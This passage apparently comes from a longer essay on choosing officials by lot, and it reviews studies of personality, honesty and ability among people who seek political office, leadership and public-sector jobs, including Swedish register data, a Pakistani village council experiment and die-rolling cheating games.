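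By the same figures, people who have thought about running average about 0.2 standard deviations (SD) below the population in honesty-humility, and people who say they have run average about 0.45 SD below. With a shortfall of 0.45 SD and two candidates, the more impressive one will be as honest as the average citizen only if the correlation between looking impressive and being honest is about 0.8, which is implausibly high. With five candidates, the correlation has to be about 0.4. If the shortfall is 0.2 SD, it has to be about 0.36 with two candidates and about 0.17 with five.

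All these figures are rough conversions of rounded results. They still suggest that self-selection on honesty is real but moderate, and that most people who want office are not especially dishonest. The difference between 0.2 and 0.45 matters a good deal, and the larger figure comes from the answers that are hardest to trust.

### Earlier studies of the Dark Triad

*Why Do They Run?* (Blais, Pruysers and Chen, 2019) was the first study to link honesty-humility to political ambition. It surveyed Canadian citizens using both the HEXACO and Dark Triad measures, and controlled for characteristics such as gender and income. Honesty-humility, extraversion and narcissism stood out as predictors. The five-country study confirms the honesty-humility result outside North America, including in countries where people vote for party lists and individual candidates get less attention.

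Other researchers have disagreed about which dark trait matters. Peterson and Palmer (2019), in *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition*, found that more Machiavellian people were more ambitious, were more likely to enjoy campaign activities and expected to do well as candidates. More narcissistic people felt qualified and thought about running, but were less interested in campaigning. The respondents were students, which Peterson acknowledges as a limitation in Susquehanna University's *Research Ties Dark Personality Traits to Political Campaigning*.

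In *Who wants to be your next political representative?*, Hart, Breeden and colleagues (2022) surveyed a convenience sample of 479 adults, who were chosen because they were easy to recruit. They asked participants how much they had thought about running, how they rated various offices, how qualified they felt and how likely they thought they were to win. People higher in grandiose narcissism, psychopathy or extraversion tended to score higher on some or all of these questions, while people higher in agreeableness, conscientiousness or neuroticism tended to score lower. Hart, Breeden and colleagues don't list Machiavellianism, which was prominent among Peterson and Palmer's students, as a predictor.

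One likely reason for the disagreement is that the three traits are hard to tell apart. For *The Dark is Rising*, Peterson and Palmer (2021) later surveyed 804 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 between the dark traits. At 0.89, two traits share about four fifths of their variation (0.89 squared is 0.79), so separating their effects relies on the remaining fifth. It makes more sense to treat such scores as a single measure of darkness.

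In Peterson and Palmer's survey, going from the bottom to the top of the combined dark scale raised the chance of having thought about running for office "many times" by about 60 percentage points, and the chance of feeling qualified or very qualified by about 40. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the five-country study, in which only about 2% of respondents had thought about running many times. The Mechanical Turk sample was unusual. For example, 93% said they had voted in the 2020 election, well above the actual turnout.

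The format of the test may have contributed too. Agreeing with any statement in the dirty dozen raises the dark score, so someone who tends to agree with statements regardless of their content will look manipulative, vain and callous, and may also claim a long-standing interest in politics. This tendency could explain why Machiavellian respondents reported more charitable activity as well as more political activity, although manipulative people may also give to charity to look good.

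### From interest to candidacy

Most people who consider running for office never do, and the traits that lead people to consider it may differ from those that lead them to run. The narcissistic students in Peterson and Palmer's study liked the idea of holding office more than they liked campaigning. If narcissists generally lose interest when they have to campaign, surveys of ambition overstate how many of them end up on the ballot.

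*Do we only have narcissists to choose from?* (2023), by Sendinc and Hatemi, reports that in a large, nationally representative American survey, narcissistic people were more likely to be interested in office and to have run for it. The survey measured narcissism by asking people whether they are narcissists. This is cruder than a full questionnaire and misses anyone who is unaware of their vanity or hides it, but the sample is better than those in earlier studies of students and online volunteers.

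A survey of actual candidates gives a different picture. *Personality and political careers* (2020), by Scott and Medeiros, compared 1,193 candidates in municipal elections in two Canadian provinces with 1,665 other citizens. The candidates were more extraverted, more open to experience and more emotionally stable, even after allowing for age, education and gender. All three traits are harmless and could well be useful in office. According to The Psychologist, 496 of the candidates won. More open candidates were slightly more likely to lose, so the traits that lead people to run don't necessarily help them win.

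Scott and Medeiros used the Big Five, however, which has no separate measure of honesty, so their study can't show whether the outgoing, calm candidates they found were also honest. The closest thing to a direct test is a 2019 study by Schumacher and Zettler, who gave a HEXACO questionnaire to candidates for the Danish parliament. These candidates rated themselves higher in honesty-humility than the general population did, which is the opposite of the five-country result.

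Van de Wardt and colleagues offer two explanations. National politicians may be more inclined than anonymous members of the public to flatter themselves in a survey. Or dishonest candidates may be more common in local politics, where most of the people in the five-country study probably ran, and drop out before reaching parliament. If the second explanation is right, parties and voters do screen for honesty, and self-selection does less damage in national politics than in local politics. Questionnaires given to the public can't settle which explanation is right, but records of who wins office, such as Sweden's population registers, can help.

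### Whether to believe the answers

Surveys that ask people to rate their own honesty will understate the problem if ambitious people with something to hide make themselves look better than they are. Van de Wardt and colleagues think this bias is small, because people have little reason to lie in an anonymous survey. They also point out that the average score for honesty-humility was only slightly higher than the average for extraversion, a trait people have less reason to exaggerate.

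The question about feeling qualified has a different weakness, because it overlaps with honesty-humility, which includes modesty. Modest people are by definition slow to claim that they are qualified for something important, so the 36-point gap in the table, the largest of the four, comes partly from asking about self-regard twice. The same problem affects the link between narcissism and people's estimates of their chances of winning. Whether someone has run for office doesn't depend on self-regard in this way.

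Some claims to have run may also be wrong because people answered carelessly. In the five-country study, 773 people, or about one in fifteen, said they had run for political office. That may be right in places with many small councils to fill, but online panels always include some people who click through a survey at random, and even a few of them can distort the results for something rare.

Suppose that 3% of the respondents, about 350 people, answered at random. Half of them, about 175, would say they had run for office, and they would make up nearly a quarter of all the supposed candidates. Their honesty-humility scores would average 4, the middle of the scale, compared with 5.1 for the whole sample. Even if the real candidates were exactly as honest as everyone else, the false ones would produce a gap of about 0.2 SD, nearly half of the gap that the survey implies. Van de Wardt and colleagues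 report on fraudulent responses in their supplementary material, and the true rate may be well below 3%. The consistency of the result across five countries doesn't rule the problem out, because surveys in any country include some careless respondents.

A result for extraversion makes the worry more serious. People in the five-country study who said they had run were slightly less extraverted than others. Van de Wardt and colleagues suggest that extraversion matters less for minor offices, which attract little publicity. But Scott and Medeiros found that municipal candidates, who also ran for local office, were more extraverted than other citizens. Random answers could explain the difference between the studies, because they would make false candidates look introverted as well as dishonest. A few false answers would affect the estimate of 0.2 SD less, because it comes from people who said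 they had thought about running, which is a much more common answer.

Extraversion could also distort the results of studies that measure only dark traits, because narcissists tend to be outgoing, and outgoing people may be drawn to politics whether or not they are vain. The HEXACO studies address this by including all six traits at once. In the five-country study, honesty-humility overlapped little with the other five traits, so its link with ambition isn't simply an effect of extraversion.

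None of the surveys can show that low honesty makes people seek office. Running a campaign might make people more cynical, or something unmeasured, such as growing up in a political family, might affect both their honesty and whether they run. Van de Wardt and colleagues think it more plausible that personality comes first, because it changes little after about age 30. This uncertainty matters less for choosing by lot than for psychology. Unless campaigning itself changed people, a draw from everyone avoids a less honest pool of candidates, whatever made them less honest.

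### Good traits that also predict ambition

Many of the traits that go with ambition are neutral or good. In the five-country study, people who were more open to experience were more likely to have thought about running, to feel qualified and to have been invited to run. More agreeable people, meaning gentler and slower to anger, were somewhat more likely to have thought about running, to have been invited and to have run, though the evidence was weaker. Political interest predicted all four outcomes. Clifford, Kirkland and Simas (2019), cited by van de Wardt and colleagues, found that more empathetic Americans were more likely to run for office.

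People who scored higher on conscientiousness were less likely to have been invited to run or to have run. Hart and colleagues also found that they had lower political ambition, although Blais and colleagues found the opposite. Conscientious people may see politics as too much of a gamble. If so, self-selection makes candidates somewhat less diligent as a group, as well as somewhat less honest.

In a 2021 survey, Peterson and Palmer compared the Dark Triad with a "Light Triad" of faith in humanity (a belief that people are basically good), humanism (valuing every person) and Kantianism (treating people as more than a means to an end). Faith in humanity was associated with feeling qualified to run, but none of the three light traits was associated with having thought about running. The dark traits predicted both more strongly. For political activity in general, such as attending rallies, the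 effect of the combined dark score was more than four times that of the light score. For charitable activity, the two effects were about equal.

That wider pattern suggests that dark traits go with many kinds of political activity, not just with wanting office. Penn State describes studies in the United States and Denmark in which more narcissistic people were more likely to contact politicians, sign petitions, donate money and vote in midterm elections. This matters for a lottery because accepting an invitation to a citizens' panel is also political activity, so narcissists may be over-represented among the people who accept.

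## Records of who reaches power

Candidates for the Danish parliament scored higher on honesty than the general public, perhaps because parties and voters had already turned away the dishonest ones. To test that kind of explanation, researchers need records of all the candidates who won, all those who lost, and everyone who never stood. Sweden keeps such records, but they cover ability, not honesty.

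### Swedish candidates from the ballot to parliament

In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues linked everyone who ran for municipal or national office in Sweden between 1982 and 2010 to the government's population registers. More than 200,000 people ran, and about 50,000 of them won a seat. The registers cover around 14 million people and include their education, occupation, income, parents and siblings.

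Two of the study's measures of ability come from the army, which used to test nearly all young men at 18 or 19. Dal Bó and colleagues had the results for men born between 1951 and 1980. A written test of reasoning gave each man a cognitive score from 1 to 9. A psychologist then interviewed those who scored at least 5 and gave them a leadership score for maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability. Good results led to better postings, so the men had a reason to try. They took the tests before their careers began, so holding office can't have raised their scores.

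The third measure, an earnings score, covers women as well. It compares a person's income with what people of the same sex, age group, education, line of work and municipality usually earn, averaged over many years. Dal Bó and colleagues left out the years when the person was a full-time politician.

This table gives the average lead over the population, in standard deviations (SD), for elections from 1991 to 2010. Some of the test figures were converted from rounded averages.

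| Measure | Stood for a council and lost | Councillors | Mayors | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings score | 0.19 | 0.58 | about 1 | 1.4 |
| Cognitive score (men) | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Leadership score (men) | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The earnings leads are as Dal Bó and colleagues report them, but their published averages imply leads about 0.05 standard deviations smaller. On every measure, ability rises with the importance of the office. Mayors did about as well on the army tests as chief executives of companies with 25 to 249 employees, who earn about 50% more than mayors.

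Dal Bó and colleagues cite work by Besley and others in which politicians with higher earnings scores also did better on several measures of political and policy success, though high earning power is not the same as being good at governing.

### Where the advantage appears

People who stood for a council and lost were only slightly abler than the public. Their lead over the public was about a third of the councillors' lead in earnings and about half of it on the army tests. It was between a fifth and two fifths of the mayors' lead. So the losing candidates already had a fair part of the councillors' advantage, but most of the advantage of people in the top posts appears later.

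Parties control most of those later steps. Swedes vote for a party's ranked list of candidates, and the party's seats go to the names at the top. Since 1998, voters have also been able to mark one candidate they prefer, but only a handful of people have overtaken others on their list this way. The largest party in the governing coalition chooses the mayor.

Ability falls fairly steadily over the first eight places on the lists, and the person in first place scores clearly higher than the rest on all three measures. The fall looks steeper in municipalities where elections are close. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that parties promote able people, especially when they risk losing. Able people may also push harder for the top places, which would produce a similar pattern even if parties didn't select for ability.

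Parties could produce these results with only a weak ability to pick the best candidates. About a quarter of council candidates won a seat. If parties ranked everyone perfectly by ability, the winners would average about 1.27 SD above the whole field. They averaged only 0.13 to 0.3 SD above it, depending on the measure, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.25 between ability and the parties' ranking. The step from councillor to mayor implies a correlation in the same range, but because only about one councillor in fifty is a mayor, even a weak preference for ability has a large effect at that step.

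These rough estimates assume that ability has the same bell-shaped spread in each group as in the population. But Swedish candidates are already slightly above average in ability, so any positive correlation would give a better result than a lottery.

A council drawn by lot from all adults would lose the councillors' entire lead in ability, 0.35 to 0.58 SD. One drawn from everyone on the ballot, winners and losers, would keep about 0.2 to 0.3 SD of it. The loss would be much larger for a single powerful post, since a mayor drawn from all adults would on average be 0.7 to 1 SD less able than Sweden's current mayors.

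### Ability or family

Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their own brothers and sisters, who grew up with the same parents and mostly the same advantages. This let them check whether coming from a rich family explained both the politicians' high test scores and their political careers.

Councillors were also well ahead of their siblings. Their lead over siblings was 78% as large as their lead over the population in leadership, 70% in cognitive ability and 74% in earnings. In earnings, for example, councillors were 0.58 SD ahead of the population and about 0.43 SD ahead of their siblings. Politicians are more often first-born, but birth order made little difference to the scores.

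The fathers of councillors had almost exactly the same spread of incomes as other men of their generation. Members of parliament came from somewhat richer homes, with fathers at about the 60th income percentile on average. Parties differ a good deal. The Conservatives attract the children of high earners and the Centre Party the children of farmers, but across all parties the differences nearly cancel out.

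In Sweden, choosing councillors and mayors by lot would therefore do little to make them more like the public in social class. It would do more to make them resemble the public in sex and country of birth. Women are 41% of councillors and 25% of mayors, and people born abroad are 14% of the population but only 6% of councillors and 3% of mayors.

### Why able people stand at all

Able Swedes have more income to lose by entering politics, as in Caselli and Morelli's model, but many run for office anyway. To explain this, Dal Bó and colleagues built a model in which people can also enjoy politics for its own sake.

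In the model, a person earns *y* when young and would earn γ*y* later in an ordinary career. Local politics is a spare-time activity, so it costs nothing at first, but it distracts people from their jobs and reduces their later earnings by a fraction δ. With probability π a local politician gets a full-time post, such as mayor, that pays *w*. If *p* is the value of enjoying politics, a person enters when

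*p* + π(*w* − (1 − δ)γ*y*) ≥ δγ*y*.

The left side is the enjoyment, *p*, plus the expected gain from a full-time post, and the right side is the damage to the person's career. Suppose that earnings normally grow by half, politics reduces later earnings by a tenth, and there is a one in twenty chance of a full-time post that pays 3. Someone who earns 1 when young will enter if *p* is at least about 0.07. Someone who earns 2 needs a *p* of at least about 0.29, so the more able person has to enjoy politics about four times as much.

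Pay seems to matter. A rise of 1 SD in a mayor's pay relative to other residents goes with leadership scores 0.28 SD higher and cognitive scores 0.19 SD higher among the people at the top of the lists. In occupations where pay rises steeply with age, the people who enter politics are also less likely to be among the abler members of their occupation. But pay can't be the whole explanation, because councillors from parties that never get to appoint the mayor are also well above the local average.

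Dal Bó and colleagues use the model to ask what would happen if parties picked politicians at random from the volunteers, a method they compare to Athenian democracy. The politicians would then be less able than the public, because most of the ablest people would not volunteer. Actual Swedish politicians are abler than the public, so Dal Bó and colleagues infer that parties favour ability.

This inference depends on the assumption that enjoyment of politics is unrelated to ability. If abler people enjoy politics more, the volunteers could be above average before any party screened them, and a draw among them would work better than the model implies. The losing candidates scored slightly above average, but this doesn't show that the volunteers were above average, because a party may have turned weaker people away before it wrote its list.

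The model also leaves out why somebody enjoys politics. A wish to improve the schools and a wish to give orders both count as *p*, and the registers don't show which of them a person has.

### What the Swedish records leave out

The study's biggest gap is that it doesn't measure honesty or love of power. The psychologists who interviewed conscripts looked for perseverance, initiative and calm under stress, all of which a dishonest person could have. The study is therefore strong evidence against the claim that politics attracts and promotes incompetent people, at least in Sweden, but it provides little evidence about whether politics attracts and promotes bad ones.

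It may also be easier to select good politicians in Sweden than elsewhere. Most councillors keep their ordinary jobs and are paid only for time spent in meetings, so the office offers little to a greedy person. Campaigns cost candidates almost nothing, because public money pays for most of them through the parties. An honest person of modest means can therefore stand without owing anybody a favour. Where candidates have to raise large sums, parties may care more about money than ability.

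Dal Bó and colleagues cite studies of mayors in Brazil and of national legislators in Italy, Argentina and the United States, all of which found that politicians were considerably better educated than the public. But education is a poor substitute for the Swedish measures. Among Swedish men, years of schooling correlate at 0.51 with the cognitive score and 0.30 with the leadership score, and in the population as a whole they correlate at only 0.08 with the earnings score. Where getting a degree depends on having rich parents, a parliament full of graduates may show only that people from rich families hold power.

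The army tests cover only men, but this is a smaller problem because the earnings score shows the same pattern for women. In the higher offices, women's lead over the population is, if anything, larger than men's.

### Disagreeable people at work

The evidence on character comes from workplaces. In *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage* (2020), Anderson, Sharps and colleagues tested whether unpleasant people get ahead. They found former students who had filled in a personality questionnaire at American universities, and asked them about their jobs an average of 14 years later. A survey of current bosses wouldn't show whether the unpleasantness or the power came first, because power can itself make people unpleasant.

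The first study had 457 participants and measured power by combining their influence over decisions, control over subordinates and rank in the organisation. People who had been 1 SD more extraverted as students had about 0.25 SD more power. For disagreeableness, a tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish, the figure was 0.045 SD (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14). In a second study of 214 other people, which also used ratings from 540 of their co-workers, the figures were 0.24 for extraversion and 0.02 for disagreeableness.

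Disagreeable people had no advantage among either men or women, in large or small organisations, or in workplaces with an aggressive or a friendly culture. Moderately disagreeable people didn't do better than the rest either.

In the second study, co-workers rated how each person behaved, and their ratings suggest why. People who intimidated others had somewhat more power (a correlation of 0.21), but people who were generous and helpful also had more power (0.36). Disagreeable people were more intimidating and less generous and helpful, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

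Anderson and colleagues stress that disagreeable people reach power as often as pleasant ones and do a lot of damage when they get there, so the results aren't evidence that organisations keep them out. A lottery would give disagreeable people power at about the same rate, or somewhat less often if the true effect were at the top of the first study's confidence interval. The most powerful tenth of people would then be about 0.25 SD more disagreeable than average, compared with 0.08 SD on the central estimate.

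The participants had all attended selective universities. About a third of the people who received an invitation to the first study took part, though their personalities didn't differ from those of people who didn't reply. Power in a company also differs from power in politics. According to SciTechDaily, Anderson said the findings don't directly address elections, but disagreeable politicians might also struggle to keep the allies they need.

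The trait measured is a further limitation. The questionnaire covered the Big Five traits, and a dishonest person can still be charming, so vanity and ruthlessness need separate evidence.

### Narcissism and becoming a leader

*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many earlier studies. It separates emergence, whether other people see somebody as a leader, from effectiveness, how well that person leads. The distinction is important for choosing by lot, because selectors would do better to ignore a trait that helps people emerge as leaders without making them effective.

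Narcissism is weakly associated with becoming a leader, but not with being an effective one. Across 18 samples with 3,131 people, its correlation with becoming a leader was 0.16 after correcting for measurement error. Across 32 samples with 5,593 people, its correlation with leaders' effectiveness was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. More narcissistic leaders did tend to rate themselves as more effective, with a correlation of 0.29.

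Most of the emergence studies put undergraduates in groups with no leader, gave them something to discuss and then asked who had led. In groups where people had known each other for less than a week, the correlation between narcissism and being seen as the leader was 0.18. Where they had known each other longer, it was 0.09, though the difference could be due to chance. The lower figure fits an earlier study by Paulhus, in which students found narcissists confident and entertaining at the first meeting but hostile and arrogant several weeks later. If voters react the same way, narcissism would help candidates most when voters know them only from short appearances.

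Extraversion explains the whole link with emergence. It has a correlation of 0.55 with narcissism and 0.33 with emergence, so the effect of narcissism at a given level of extraversion is

(0.16 − 0.55 × 0.33) / (1 − 0.55²) ≈ −0.03.

Groups choose outgoing people, many of whom happen to be narcissists. An employer who knows this could look for quiet people who lead well. The comparison with a lottery doesn't change, because the group ends up with a more narcissistic leader whatever its reasons were.

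However, the difference is small. With a correlation of 0.16, a group of ten would pick a leader at most about 0.25 SD more narcissistic than its average member. A shift of that size matters more at the extremes: if 2% of people are narcissistic enough to be dangerous in a powerful job, about 3.6% of leaders would be. Drawing leaders by lot would bring this back to 2%, but it would also give up whatever ability the group had recognised. That may be worthwhile for a student discussion group but not for a Swedish town, where parties choose mayors who are 0.7 to 1 SD above the public in ability.

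Grijalva and colleagues also argue that a moderate amount of narcissism is best for a leader. In six samples totaling 1,713 working adults, supervisors tended to rate moderately narcissistic people highest. But this pattern was statistically clear in only two of the samples and explained well under 1% of the differences in ratings, so it is a weak reason to prefer moderately narcissistic leaders.

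### Psychopathy

In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) did a similar meta-analysis for psychopathic tendencies, among which they count boldness. They drew on 92 studies, according to Iowa State University (2018), where Credé works, and found that people with such tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders. Credé describes the relationship as weak and says there is no evidence that psychopaths fill every executive suite, although popular books often make similar claims.

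In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms add that leaders with psychopathic tendencies were slightly less effective and that their employees strongly disliked them. So these tendencies, unlike narcissism, are associated with slightly worse leadership as well as a slightly better chance of becoming a leader. A more recent meta-analysis, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, found that among employees in general, those with more psychopathic traits did their own work less well, helped colleagues less and did more to harm their employers.

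The results differed between men and women. Men with psychopathic tendencies were more likely than other men to become leaders, while women with such tendencies got lower ratings for effectiveness. Landay and Harms think people excuse ruthlessness in men and punish it in women. They conclude that organisations are failing to screen out dangerous men. A lottery would remove the small advantage these men have, but it wouldn't screen them out either.

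## Experiments on who comes forward

Surveys and population registers describe the people who seek posts under current conditions. They can't show whether other people would come forward if recruiters described a post differently, or if it offered fewer chances to steal. Researchers have tested the first change in Pakistani villages and the second in a laboratory.

### Village councils in Pakistan

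In May 2015 the province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, in north-west Pakistan, elected its first village councils. Each council has 10 to 15 members, represents about 6,500 voters and decides how to spend roughly $20,000 a year. Candidates could not run under a party's name. In *Good Politicians*, Gulzar and Khan (2023) used the election to test whether how an office is described affects who runs for it.

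Before the election, staff from a local charity called on about 48 households in each of 192 villages, spoke to 9,310 men and invited each of them to a public meeting. In every village they explained when the election was and who could stand, and in 48 villages they said nothing more. In another 72 they added that councillors could improve schools and health services and protect the rights of the poor. In the remaining 72 they said that councillors would gain respect, influence and useful connections, and that their children would find it easier to enter politics.

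Gulzar and Khan then checked the official candidate lists for the men's names. About 2.1% of the men in villages given the message about status ran for the council. The rate was 1.8 percentage points higher in villages given the message about helping. Men there were also 1.2 points more likely to win a seat, more than double the rate in the status villages. Voters were evidently willing to elect these men if they ran, which fits Caselli and Morelli's argument that voters may elect bad politicians only because no better ones are on the ballot.

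In the villages with neither message, 3.0% of the men ran. The message about status may have discouraged some men, and the message about helping may have encouraged others, but either difference from 3.0% could be due to chance.

A year later, Gulzar and Khan asked 1,318 villagers how they would divide 100 rupees among the things a council can pay for. Villagers wanted most of the money to go on services such as water, health and waste disposal, while councils spent most of it on roads, street lights and other construction. To measure the disagreement, Gulzar and Khan sorted spending into four categories and calculated

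*d* = √(Σ(*B* − *C*)²),

where *B* is the percentage that the council spent on a category, *C* is the percentage that villagers wanted, and the sum covers all four. The distance was 9.4 points, or 13%, smaller in the helping villages than in the status villages. Villagers there were also 17 points more likely to say they were satisfied with the council's projects.

This is a large effect for so few new councillors, since a rise of 1.2 points among 48 men is only about 0.6 of a councillor per village. One councillor can have a lot of influence, because the candidate with the most votes chairs the council and no budget passes without approval from the chair or deputy. But the public meetings may also have made villagers stricter with whoever won. Gulzar and Khan found no change in what villagers wanted or in how often they met councillors, though they can't rule out that villagers demanded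 more when they met them. They registered their analysis of candidacy and election in advance, but not their analysis of spending, so the evidence about who ran is stronger than the evidence about how well the winners governed.

### Why an audience mattered

Gulzar and Khan also varied where the men heard the message. Staff gave it only in the private conversations in a third of the helping villages, only at the public meeting in another third, and in both places in the rest. Gulzar and Khan divided the status villages the same way. The table shows how much the helping villages differed from the status villages in each case.

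| Where staff gave the message | Ran for the council | Won a seat | Distance between spending and villagers' wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In private only | −0.4 points | +0.3 points | +9.4 |
| In public only | +2.2 points | +1.1 points | −18.2 |
| In both | +3.8 points | +2.3 points | −18.8 |

The differences in the first row could all be due to chance. Each row compares only 48 villages, and Gulzar and Khan treat the results as suggestive.

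Their explanation is that a man who wants to help his village may still not run if his neighbours will think he is after status. A private conversation may change his view of the office without changing how they will see him. He has reason to expect suspicion. In a 2022 national survey by Gallup Pakistan, 81% of people agreed that politicians enter politics for influence and status, and only 28% agreed that they enter it to serve their community.

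A public meeting also gives neighbours a chance to nominate someone. After candidates filed their papers, Gulzar and Khan asked them whether their clan or neighbourhood had nominated them. Compared with the message about status, the message about helping raised the share of men who ran with such a nomination by 1.8 percentage points. Taken at face value, nominated men account for the entire rise in candidacy, which was the same size. However, candidates may be especially keen to say that others asked them to run when their village has just heard a talk about public service.

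Aristotle complained that only an ambitious man would ask for a seat among Sparta's elders. These villages seem to have had men who wouldn't ask for a seat but would accept a nomination. Voters could choose them without a lottery or the compulsory service Aristotle favored.

Talking about service in public could also give selfish men a respectable excuse to run. Gulzar and Khan could check this roughly because staff had asked the men beforehand how strongly they agreed with four statements, such as that elected representatives serve people by solving their problems. The message about helping raised candidacy by 2.6 points among the half who agreed most, which implies a rise of about 1 point among the other half. Most of the extra candidates therefore came from the half who were more public-spirited by their own account, but many came from the other half.

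In the worked example with 10,000 people, the unfit were five times as likely to volunteer as the fit. The experiments show that such a ratio can change with how the same council seat is described. A government that dislikes its candidates can therefore try a different invitation before it gives up on elections, though presumably the invitation works only while people believe it. Organisers of a lottery also have to think about wording if people can refuse to serve, since recipients learn from the letter what the role is for.

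### How dice reveal cheating

Several other researchers have measured honesty, which the Pakistani experiment didn't, with games in which people can lie for money and no one can prove it. They then compared the results with the jobs people want.

In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2018), Barfort, Harmon and colleagues had 862 students at the University of Copenhagen play an online guessing game. In each of 40 rounds, a student thought of a number from 1 to 6, watched a die roll on the screen and only then reported the number. Each match earned 2 kroner, about 33 US cents. An honest player would get 6.7 matches on average and have a 12% chance of getting ten or more, but 73% of the students reported at least ten.

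The number of matches also gives an estimate of how often somebody cheats. A player who cheats in a fraction θ of the rounds wins all of those and a sixth of the others, so the expected share of wins is 1/6 + (5/6)θ. If the player reports *Y* matches in 40 rounds, the estimate is

θ = (6/5) × (*Y*/40 − 1/6).

A player who reports 20 matches gets an estimate of 40%. Luck typically shifts an honest player's estimate by about 7 percentage points in either direction, so one person's score is weak evidence against them. But luck largely cancels out in a group, shifting the average of 100 honest players by only about 0.7 points. Barfort and colleagues estimate that 14 to 17% of the students hardly ever cheated and 17 to 23% cheated nearly every time.

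Lying about a die roll for a few kroner is very different from taking bribes. The best evidence that the two are related comes from India, where Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, gave a similar game to 165 government nurses. In an earlier experiment, Hanna and another colleague had checked the nurses' attendance at random times over two years. The link between the game and behavior at work was modest. Nurses who reported more points than the median were 7.1% more likely to have been fraudulently absent.

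### Who wants a government job?

Hanna and Wang's main sample was 669 final-year students from seven universities in Bangalore. Each student rolled a die 42 times and earned more for higher numbers. Counting one point per spot, an honest player would average 147 points and exceed about 173 only once in a hundred attempts. About 34% of the students exceeded that level.

The students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job, and students who behaved more generously in another game were less likely to want one. Both results fit the claim that the wrong people come forward, but the difference in honesty is small. If half of the students count as cheats, and cheats are 1.063 times as likely as the others to want the job, then cheats make up 51.5% of those who want it. Drawing lots among all the students would therefore hardly change the share of cheats chosen. The true link between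 cheating and wanting the job is probably somewhat stronger, because luck with the dice puts some students in the wrong group.

Hanna and Wang also asked whether a civil service examination makes matters worse. In their model, a government job pays *k* whatever the person's ability, while private employers pay *f*(*A*), which rises with ability *A*. The government job also brings a benefit *g*(*P*, *C*), which is larger for people with more public spirit *P* or a greater willingness to cheat *C*. Preparing for the examination costs *e*(*A*), which is lower for able people. Somebody applies if

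*k* + *g*(*P*, *C*) − *e*(*A*) > *f*(*A*).

An able person who takes a government job gives up a better private salary, and so needs more public spirit or more bribes to want the job. An examination that selects the ablest applicants could therefore select the most corrupt ones. But if able people also find the examination much easier, the effect can disappear or reverse. Among the Bangalore students, cheating predicted the wish for a government job about equally well at different levels of ability, so selecting the ablest would not have changed the level of dishonesty.

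The students who want government jobs may also differ from the people who end up in them. Only about 9% of the nurses scored above the level that 34% of the students had passed. This doesn't contradict the result for students, because nurses differ from students in many ways.

In Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world, Barfort and colleagues found the opposite. Students of law, economics and political science ranked eight kinds of job. Those who put public administration first or second cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The average for all the students was 42%, so officials drawn by lot from the whole group would be less honest than the students who already want the work.

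Van de Wardt and colleagues also surveyed Danes and found that those who scored low on honesty-humility were more likely to have considered running for office. The two studies used different measures and sampled different kinds of people, but both results may be right. Administrative jobs in Denmark pay less than private work and bring little public attention, whereas elected office offers attention and status, so administration may attract honest people while elected office attracts less honest ones.

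Attitudes to money explain part of the Danish result. Students who gave more to charity in another task cheated less and were more likely to want public work, and the reverse was true of those who cared most about pay. When Barfort and colleagues asked the students to choose between their favourite public and private jobs at nine different pay gaps, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest students. In Denmark, where officials rarely take bribes, low pay seems to keep out people who are mainly interested in money, whereas Caselli and Morelli expected better rewards to bring in able and honest politicians.

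### The pattern by level of corruption

The studies in India and Denmark suggest that corrupt governments attract dishonest applicants and honest governments attract honest ones. Evidence from Ukraine is consistent with this. Gans-Morse (2022), in *Self-Selection into Corrupt Judiciaries*, compared students at an elite Ukrainian law academy who wanted to be judges, prosecutors or investigators with others who wanted to be defence attorneys or commercial lawyers. The first group was more willing to cheat and bribe in experimental games, and was less altruistic.

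*Self-Selection into Public Service When Corruption is Widespread* (Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues, 2021) reports a different pattern from similar games with students at two Russian universities. Despite the high level of corruption in Russian government, students who wanted public jobs were less willing to cheat or bribe than those who wanted private ones, and more altruistic. One explanation is that people join the Russian civil service honest and become corrupt there. If so, changing who joins would do little good, and drawing officials by lot from all the students would bring in slightly less honest and less altruistic recruits.

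Barfort and colleagues also cite a study in Indonesia by Alatas and others that found no link between bribery in a game and wanting a public job, though Hanna and Wang note that it included only 60 students. Denmark is the only low-corruption country among these five, so the rule is at best a tendency.

Countries also differ in much more than corruption, whereas a laboratory experiment can change only the opportunity to steal. In *Self-Selection into corruption*, Brassiolo, Estrada and colleagues (2021) let people choose between two contracts for different tasks and introduced a chance to take graft under one of them. That contract then attracted the most dishonest participants and drove away the most honest. In an earlier version of the study, Brassiolo and colleagues concluded that the graft they observed was caused mainly by who chose the contract, rather than by the temptation itself.

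That conclusion applies to their laboratory, and temptation clearly matters too, since the randomly appointed leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment also took extra money. But the conclusion makes audits more attractive than they first appear. An audit that makes stealing difficult restrains whoever holds the post and also makes the post less appealing to thieves, while a lottery affects only who holds it.

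### An advertisement for prison life

In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues randomly assigned male students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. They stopped the planned two-week study after six days because some of the guards had become cruel. Zimbardo concluded that a powerful situation can make good people behave badly. Random assignment supports this as an explanation of why the guards and prisoners behaved differently, but it can't show that the students were typical, because they had all answered an advertisement for "a psychological study of prison life".

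In *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, Carnahan and McFarland tested whether the words "of prison life" attract unusual people. In 2004 they placed almost the same advertisement as Zimbardo's in three university newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee, and a version without those words in three others. Both versions offered male students $70 a day for one to two weeks. Like Zimbardo's team, they turned away applicants with a history of mental illness or antisocial behaviour.

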